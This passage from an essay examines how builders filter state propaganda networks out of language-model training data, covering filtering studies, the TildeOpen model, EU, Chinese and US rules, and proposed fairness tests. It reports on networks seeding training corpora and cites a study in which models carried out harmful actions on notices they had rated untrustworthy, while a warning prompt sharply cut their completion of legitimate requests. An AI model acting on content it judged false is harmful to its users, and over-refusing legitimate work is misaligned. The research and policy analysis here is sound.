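*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) shows why builders keep using strict filters anyway. It compared German models trained repeatedly on small, high-quality collections with models trained once on larger, less filtered ones. The models trained on the small collections consistently performed better, and they were still improving after seven passes. However, German has far more text than Uyghur or Montenegrin. The tests also measured general ability, so a model could score well even if filtering had removed most of the text from one region or political camp.

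### Removing a whole subject

The strongest response is to delete every page on a subject, whoever published it. For the invented network, this would delete 396,000 pages by other publishers along with the network's 40,000.

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from an attempt to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

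On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also largely resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 300 million tokens of it. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and their two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

In a final training stage, the strong blocklist filter deleted 9.36% of documents. When the researchers had a classifier review the documents the blocklist had flagged, they deleted only 4.96%, so nearly half of the original deletions were unnecessary according to the classifier. A blocklist for a political subject would probably do worse, since words such as "Taiwan" and "sovereignty" appear in propaganda, news reports and fact-checks alike.

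How far the result applies to politics depends on the kind of claim. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They point out that when other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. A false report that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition is close to precise knowledge, so removing the pages that make the claim might well prevent a model from learning it. A habit of describing a government favourably is closer to a general tendency, and a model can pick it up from many pages on other subjects that a topic filter would leave in place.

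Filtering also fails when the missing text reaches the model another way. The filtered models answered biology questions well once the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A chatbot that had learned nothing about Taiwan would have to rely on its search results, which in Mandarin could easily come from a state news agency, and it would have less background knowledge for judging them.

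### The case for keeping some propaganda

A model that has never seen propaganda may be worse at recognising it. That would matter because people use language models to classify news, moderate posts and explain what is misleading about an article.

The best support comes from experiments on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to about a quarter of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language, but their own output was also more toxic. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, however, models trained with some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained without it. The researchers don't recommend a share as high as a quarter.

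Propaganda is harder to recognise than toxicity. An insult is usually recognisable from its wording, but a false report about a diplomatic meeting can read exactly like a true one. Recognising the report as false requires knowing what happened at the meeting, and more examples of the same propaganda won't provide that knowledge.

Researchers have tested the idea on propaganda itself, but only with small models. In a 2020 competition, teams had to find the passages in news articles that used propaganda techniques such as loaded language. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu further trained BERT, an early Google model, on more than nine million fake, suspicious or highly partisan articles (*UPB at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, 2020). Its F1 score rose from 37.6% to 46.8% when they split the articles into paragraphs, but didn't improve when they split them into sentences. They didn't compare it with a model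 further trained on ordinary news, so some of the gain may come from training on more news of any kind.

Another team in the competition, Khosla, Joshi and colleagues (2020), gained only a fraction of a point, less than half, using 10,000 articles from propaganda sites and 10,000 from mainstream outlets (*LTIatCMU at SemEval-2020 Task 11*). This was a tiny amount of text compared with the first team's. Both teams added propaganda to a finished model, so their results don't show whether a large model loses anything if propaganda is missing from its pretraining, which is what a corpus builder needs to know.

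The mix of propaganda matters as well as the amount. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained models on left-leaning or right-leaning text and then taught them to detect misinformation. The models' overall accuracy barely changed, but they differed in how well they handled claims from different partisan sources. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) likewise found that a propaganda classifier appears to need politically diverse examples. A corpus with a lot of one government's propaganda and little of its rivals' may therefore produce a model that is good at spotting only some propaganda.

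Recognising bad information doesn't guarantee a model will resist it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, showed five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, asked how credible each one was, and then asked the models to act on it. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A warning in the prompt cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%. The study tested tool use rather than answers to political questions, where the same gap between judgement and behaviour could exist.

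These results support keeping a limited sample of propaganda, but not letting a network make up 9% of the text on a subject. The 4,000 pages left under the hypothetical cap would still give a model many examples.

A builder can also remove the propaganda from the pretraining data and teach the model about it later, with corrections attached. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,611 false claims, each paired with a fact-checker's correction. These pairs made up 5% of the training examples. The models' average rate of rejecting new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. When the training claims were all about health, the rejection rate was 84.2% for health claims but only 61.8% for political ones, so the examples need to cover the subjects that matter. Raza and colleagues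 also warn that using too many of these examples could make a model refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation. They would use mainly claims that fact-checkers have clearly discredited, so the method would not suit a dispute such as the status of Taiwan.

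## Which exclusions can be justified, and who should decide?

Whichever method a builder uses, someone has to choose the sources to cap, label or delete. Few people would defend the Pravda network, but a rule written for it will also apply to other sources, including some that most people would want to keep. A builder could act against a source on five grounds: the law requires it, the source deceives people about who runs it, it inflates its volume artificially, its claims are false, or its viewpoint is objectionable.

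### The case for and against each ground

Of the grounds for excluding text, the law is the hardest for a builder to ignore, because breaking it can bring fines. People can also challenge a law in court. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that RT France challenged its 2022 EU ban and lost. But laws differ between countries. The paper also notes that publicly opposing the invasion of Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison in Russia. A deletion therefore isn't right just because the law requires it, since a builder in Moscow could cite the law as a reason to delete reporting that a builder in Riga wants to keep.

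Acting against deception spares the builder from judging anyone's opinions. A site that poses as a local newspaper prevents readers and corpus builders from judging it by its real owner's record, whether that owner is Russian, Israeli or American. However, some honest writers also hide who they are. A blogger in Russia or Iran may stay anonymous to avoid prison, so the rule should cover invented identities but not anonymity.

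A model learns from an article's words, and a covert mirror may carry exactly the same words as the state broadcaster it copies. This makes it harder to justify rejecting an article from a mirror of RT while accepting the same article from RT itself. The best justification is that the mirror escapes any cap, weight or label the builder has put on RT. That supports counting the mirror's pages as RT's, but not necessarily deleting them.

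An operator who puts one article on 97 sites gains influence over a model without persuading anyone else to publish it. A model builder can remove the extra copies without judging what the article says. But legitimate articles are also copied widely. When 500 newspapers print a Reuters report, 500 editors have chosen to publish it. The builder could try to count independent choices instead of copies, but these are also hard to identify, because hundreds of Chinese editors who print the same state-scripted article may represent a single choice.

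Falsehood seems the most natural ground for excluding text, since nobody benefits when a model learns that millions of Taiwanese signed a petition that never existed. This ground works better for single claims than for whole sources. If 5% of an outlet's 10,000 articles are false, blocking the outlet removes 500 false articles and 9,500 others. But even for a single false claim, deleting every page that mentions it would also delete the fact-checks. Fact-checkers also can't settle disputes such as the status of Taiwan.

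Exclusions based on viewpoint are the most contested. Defenders can point out that newspapers and libraries also select material, and that no corpus is neutral. A company may reasonably not want its model to repeat hatred of a minority. But chatbot users can't see what the builders left out, whereas newspaper readers can compare one paper with another. A company that removes views for being objectionable will also find it hard to protest when a government tells it to remove views the government dislikes.

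### Five hard cases

The table applies the five grounds to sources that are harder to judge than Pravda.

| Source | Law | Deception | Inflated volume | False claims | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly state-funded broadcaster | Banned in some countries | No | No | Varies | Rival states object |
| Covert mirror of that broadcaster | Sometimes banned | Yes | Yes | Same as the original | Same as the original |
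| News agency with many reprints | Rarely banned | No | Many copies, but licensed | Few | Few object |
| Exile outlet funded by a foreign government | Often banned at home | Not if it discloses the funding | No | Varies | Its home government objects |
| Domestic partisan content farm | Usually legal | Yes, if it poses as local news | Yes | Varies | The rival party objects |

State funding alone is a poor test for excluding a broadcaster, because it would put the BBC World Service in the same group as RT. A test of editorial control separates them, but someone has to keep judging who controls each broadcaster. For example, a builder who applied Li and colleagues' 2025 labels to the whole archive would penalise Voice of America articles from years when the broadcaster was independent.

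The mirror should get no better treatment than the broadcaster, so if the builder caps the broadcaster at 1% of the training text on a subject, that 1% should cover both. The builder needs good evidence that the mirror copies the broadcaster, but doesn't have to decide whether the articles are true.

A rule against high volume would affect a news agency like Reuters before it affected most propaganda networks. Removing duplicates of the agency's articles is defensible if the builder treats it as routine cleanup and not as a penalty. The builder shouldn't give the remaining copy of an article a lower weight because there were once 500 others.

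A careless rule does the most harm when it excludes exile outlets. An exile outlet's home government may already call it a foreign agent because of its funding, and a builder who excludes all foreign-funded media would penalize it for the same reason. In a small language, such an outlet may publish most of the independent reporting on its country. Disclosed funding is a good reason to label the outlet, and perhaps to limit how much of its text is used on subjects that directly concern its funder.

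Builders may hesitate to apply their rules to a domestic partisan content farm, even if it behaves just like a foreign network and publishes AI-written articles on dozens of sites that pretend to be local newspapers. Acting against it will bring accusations of political censorship, especially if only one party has such a farm at the time. Builders can defend the decision much better if they set the same cap for all operators before looking at their politics, rather than afterwards.

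### TildeOpen

Developers of language models rarely explain political exclusions in public. One exception is Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian language technology company Tilde, who filtered state propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen. This open model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. As far as they know, nobody had previously filtered a language model's training data for state propaganda in this way.

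They began by blocking domains in every language. The blocklists covered spam, unsafe content and known sources of disinformation, as well as domains under EU sanctions or restrictions from Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text.

They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

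The corpus has 77.5 billion distinct Russian tokens. If that is the amount left after filtering, and the deleted documents were of average length, the topic filter removed about 4 billion Russian tokens, compared with 9.8 billion tokens in the whole Latvian part of the corpus.

Bergmanis and colleagues' main reason is that Russian law suppresses one side of the argument. They cite the 2022 law against opposing the war and a later law that expanded restrictions on publishing about LGBT subjects. They argue that Russian text on these subjects therefore reflects what people can safely say rather than what they think, and that a model would learn this one-sided picture. Writers in the corpus's other languages, they believe, can express a range of opinions.

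This is a better argument than one based on viewpoint alone, because it concerns what a government has done to its press. It also fits the link that Waight and colleagues found between press freedom and models' answers. But the filter doesn't match the argument well. The web collections Tilde used span many years, and much of their text was written before March 2022, when the new law took effect. Deleting only later documents would have matched the argument better. The team also applied the topic filter only to Russian, although the corpus includes Turkish and Turkey has prosecuted many journalists.

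The team also cites the estimate of the Pravda network's output and NewsGuard's audit of chatbots. This evidence is weaker because neither source shows that Russian-language forum posts or history articles are propaganda.

Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking sanctioned domains as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, but this is also less certain than they suggest. By their own account, the EU ban covers broadcasting and distribution, and training a model on an article is not clearly either one. Publishing a corpus containing the article would be much closer to distribution. They also say that the Latvian regulator's decisions bind the whole EU, but a national regulator normally decides only for its own country. Finally, they count the Pravda network among the sanctioned domains, but DFRLab reported sanctions on the company that runs it, which may not ban the sites' articles.

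### Does removing a topic also remove dissent?

A single cluster very probably contains opposing views, because the clustering method sorts documents by subject and not by opinion. It counts words and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "Russia attacked Ukraine" from "Ukraine attacked Russia", except by the case endings in Russian text. An article about the war from Meduza, a Russian exile outlet based in Latvia, could easily end up in the same cluster as one from a state news agency.

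Suppose a corpus has 100,000 Russian documents on the war, of which 90,000 follow the official line and 10,000 oppose it. If a topic filter removes 80% of each kind, 18,000 official documents and 2,000 opposing ones remain. The subject takes up much less of the corpus, but there are still nine official documents for every opposing one.

Filtering could even worsen the balance between official and opposing documents. In 2022 Russia's media regulator ordered outlets not to call the invasion a war, so clusters with war-related keywords could contain a disproportionate amount of independent reporting. If the filter removed 70% of 90,000 official documents and 90% of 10,000 opposing ones, 27,000 and 1,000 would remain, and the ratio would rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1.

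A list of outlets to keep would help. Suppose that half of the 10,000 opposing documents come from known exile outlets and the builder exempts those outlets from the filter. If the filter still removed 80% of the other half, 6,000 opposing documents would remain alongside the 18,000 official ones, so the ratio would fall to 3 to 1. The builder would have to compile the list by hand, which is practical for a few dozen outlets.

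Tilde's filter probably left in a lot of political text. It covered four subjects but removed only 5% of documents, while politics alone made up 7.9% of the English web text that Wettig and colleagues classified. The comparison is rough because the languages and methods differ. If much political text did remain, the one-sidedness that worried the team may also remain.

The model can also learn about the war from other languages, including 26.6 billion tokens of Ukrainian, so it may answer a question in Russian with views it learned from Ukrainian or Polish text. Some people would call that a correction and others a new bias, but no one has measured whether it happens.

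Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may have removed "societal and cultural nuances" found in places such as forums, and that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They didn't test it for political bias, and they explain that most bias tests exist only in English and reflect American culture. They also say that training at this scale costs too much to repeat with different data.

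The lack of a standard test makes it hard to compare TildeOpen with other models, but a smaller experiment could still have measured the filter's effect. The team could have trained two small models, one on data that included the deleted clusters and one on data that didn't, and asked both the same questions in Russian about the war, Soviet history and LGBT people. Russian speakers with different political views could then have compared the answers. Small models may not behave like a 30-billion-parameter one, but the experiment would have provided some evidence.

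### What governments ask for

Governments have begun to make rules about training data and model answers, but these rules have very different aims.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions | No broadcasting or distribution of content from listed Russian state outlets | First adopted in March 2022, upheld in court that July |
| EU AI Act | A public summary of a model's training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026, with a year longer for older models |
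| Two Chinese national standards | Screening of every source, records of origin, a mix of domestic and foreign text | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| White House memo M-26-04 | Truthful and ideologically neutral models for federal agencies | Expires on 11 December 2027 unless extended |
| US General Services Administration clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective | In effect since 19 October 2026, formal rulemaking to follow |

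**The European Union** bans certain outlets but otherwise mainly asks for disclosure. Developers must publish a summary of their training content in the format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary has to list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, but the Commission will not audit the content itself, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Compliance is incomplete. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, counts the summaries published by early August.

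The summaries exist largely to help copyright holders. A list of the largest websites would show whether a developer used RT, but it could miss a network that spreads its pages over hundreds of small domains. It also wouldn't show that a developer had left out certain subjects from the listed sites.

China has the most detailed rules on sources. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a developer must sample each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source at all. Excluding a source just over the limit therefore removes about 19 acceptable pages for every bad one.

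The standard's list of unacceptable content mixes nearly all the grounds for exclusion. It includes copyright violations, false and harmful information, ethnic hatred, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and "harming the national image". An exile outlet that reports on abuses in China could easily exceed 5%, while a covert mirror of Chinese state media would probably pass. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, translated an earlier draft on training data as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. A note to the translation says that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

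Other Chinese requirements would be useful in any country. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) requires developers to record the web address of every sample taken from a website. With those records, a developer could measure a network's topic share and trace a later problem to its source. The specification also recommends checking for deliberately poisoned data, but assessors treat this check as optional.

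One of its rules requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in one language counts as a type. If every domain were a separate source, a corpus could contain no more than 100 domains per language. Developers can presumably avoid this limit by counting a whole dataset as one source, which the companion standard allows. But any check on sources would then miss a propaganda network inside a large dataset, and only the later filtering of individual items could catch it.

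Developers who use foreign text must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic text. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese term translated as "foreign" covers Taiwan and Hong Kong. A developer who collects Taiwanese newspaper articles about the island's status therefore has to combine them with text from the mainland.

These standards are formally recommendations, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the strictest parts. But they support a compulsory process in which services that can shape public opinion must register with the authorities. In January and February, 48 services did so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The rules may change again, since the government announced in June that it would refine them (MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan*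 (2026)).

**The United States** regulates the models its government buys, and its rules mainly concern the models' answers. President Trump's order of July 2025 requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma, so the neutrality rule names one side's ideas as the problem. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must request basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained the model, and may ask for more.

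The optional questions cover training done abroad, changes made to comply with another government's rules, and pretraining steps that affect factual accuracy. A company that removed sanctioned Russian domains for the European market might therefore have to report this to an American agency. The order forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Publishing the list of removed domains could help a company meet that condition, although the memo doesn't say so.

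The wording has already started to diverge. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" language from its contract clause (Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft that included this language (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to stop using them at any time. The clause took effect as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, and a formal rule will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

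The Pentagon kept the original language. In a 20 October memo, it told its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to both must therefore satisfy two descriptions of neutrality.

A single corpus might not satisfy all three governments. Reporting by exiled Uyghur journalists could push a source over the Chinese limit. If a developer removed the source for that reason, it might have to tell American buyers, and a European reader could notice that the sites were missing from the public summary. The developer could train separate models for each market, but then people in different countries would get different accounts of the same events.

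### Tests for a fair exclusion

Because people disagree about the grounds, it may be easier to agree on a procedure. Six tests seem reasonable, though each has opponents.

The builder should apply the same rule to every state. TildeOpen's topic filter doesn't yet do this, but it could if the team applied their reasoning to every language in which the law punishes one side. China's standard doesn't either, because it protects only China's image. EU governments would object to a uniform rule, since their sanctions name Russian outlets in response to a particular war. Many Americans would object if the rule also limited Radio Free Asia. The builder can still treat broadcasters differently, but has to state the difference in terms that any broadcaster could meet, such as editorial independence.

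A builder should also act on evidence of deceptive conduct, such as a false identity or dozens of sites under one hidden operator, and not on the opinions a site publishes. People who want to remove hate speech whoever publishes it will find this rule too weak. A bigger drawback, for anyone worried about propaganda, is that the rule would exclude almost none of the state text that government-controlled newspapers publish openly. The best evidence that state text changes a model's answers concerns these newspapers. Builders can add independent text or limit how much one operator supplies without accusing anyone of deception.

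The builder should choose the mildest exclusion that works. For the invented network, this means capping its text before blocking it, and blocking it before deleting all text on the subject. Company lawyers may prefer a complete block because it is easier to defend to a regulator. Security specialists may argue that a determined operator will get around anything milder. If they are right in a particular case, they should be able to show that the milder measure failed.

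Publishing the list of excluded sources lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the probable confusion of Ukrainska Pravda with the Pravda network. Delaying publication would make the list less useful to operators, but companies would still worry about lawsuits and angry governments.

An excluded publisher needs a way to appeal before pretraining, since a successful appeal afterwards would help only with the next model. Large developers would dislike the delay, and an operator with 200 sites could file 200 appeals. Accepting only one appeal per operator would limit this, but it would also require the operator to say who runs the sites, which a covert network can't do honestly without exposing itself. An exile outlet with staff still in its home country would need to give that information in confidence. Offering appeals to the millions of sites that lose pages to automatic quality filters would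 be impractical, so the right to appeal should cover only exclusions of a named source or subject.

Finally, the builder should compare the model's answers with and without the exclusion. The comparison should test for what the exclusion was meant to prevent and for what it might damage, such as knowledge of the country or the ability to explain both sides of a dispute. Builders will object to the cost, as the Tilde team did, and a small test could miss a real effect. But without any test, a builder can't know whether the milder measure would have worked.

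### Who should decide?

Governments are badly placed to choose sources for everyone, because they have a direct interest in what models output about them. They are better placed to require records and disclosure, which don't depend on anyone's view of a war. Some of the best investigators work for governments. VIGINUM, for example, published enough technical evidence for others to check its conclusions.

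In practice, companies and other corpus builders have to make the final decision about what to exclude, since they know their own pipelines and do the filtering. But they also want to please their customers, and a large government contract gives them a reason to remove whatever might offend the buyer. An outside panel could hear appeals and check that the builder followed its published rules. The panel would need members from more than one side of the disputes it handles, and whoever pays them should have no influence over their decisions.

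Builders of open corpora can also leave the suspect pages in and publish a separate file that identifies them, so that each team training a model can decide how to handle them. This suits researchers who study propaganda, and it makes mistakes easy to reverse. But those teams may know less about the sources than the builders do, and distributing banned outlets' articles could break the law in the EU.

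There is also a case for letting different builders decide differently. If most of them adopted the same blocklist, a single mistaken entry could remove an independent newspaper from the training data of most new models. Shared blocklists do save work, though, and a small team may have no other way to identify a network that operates in forty languages.
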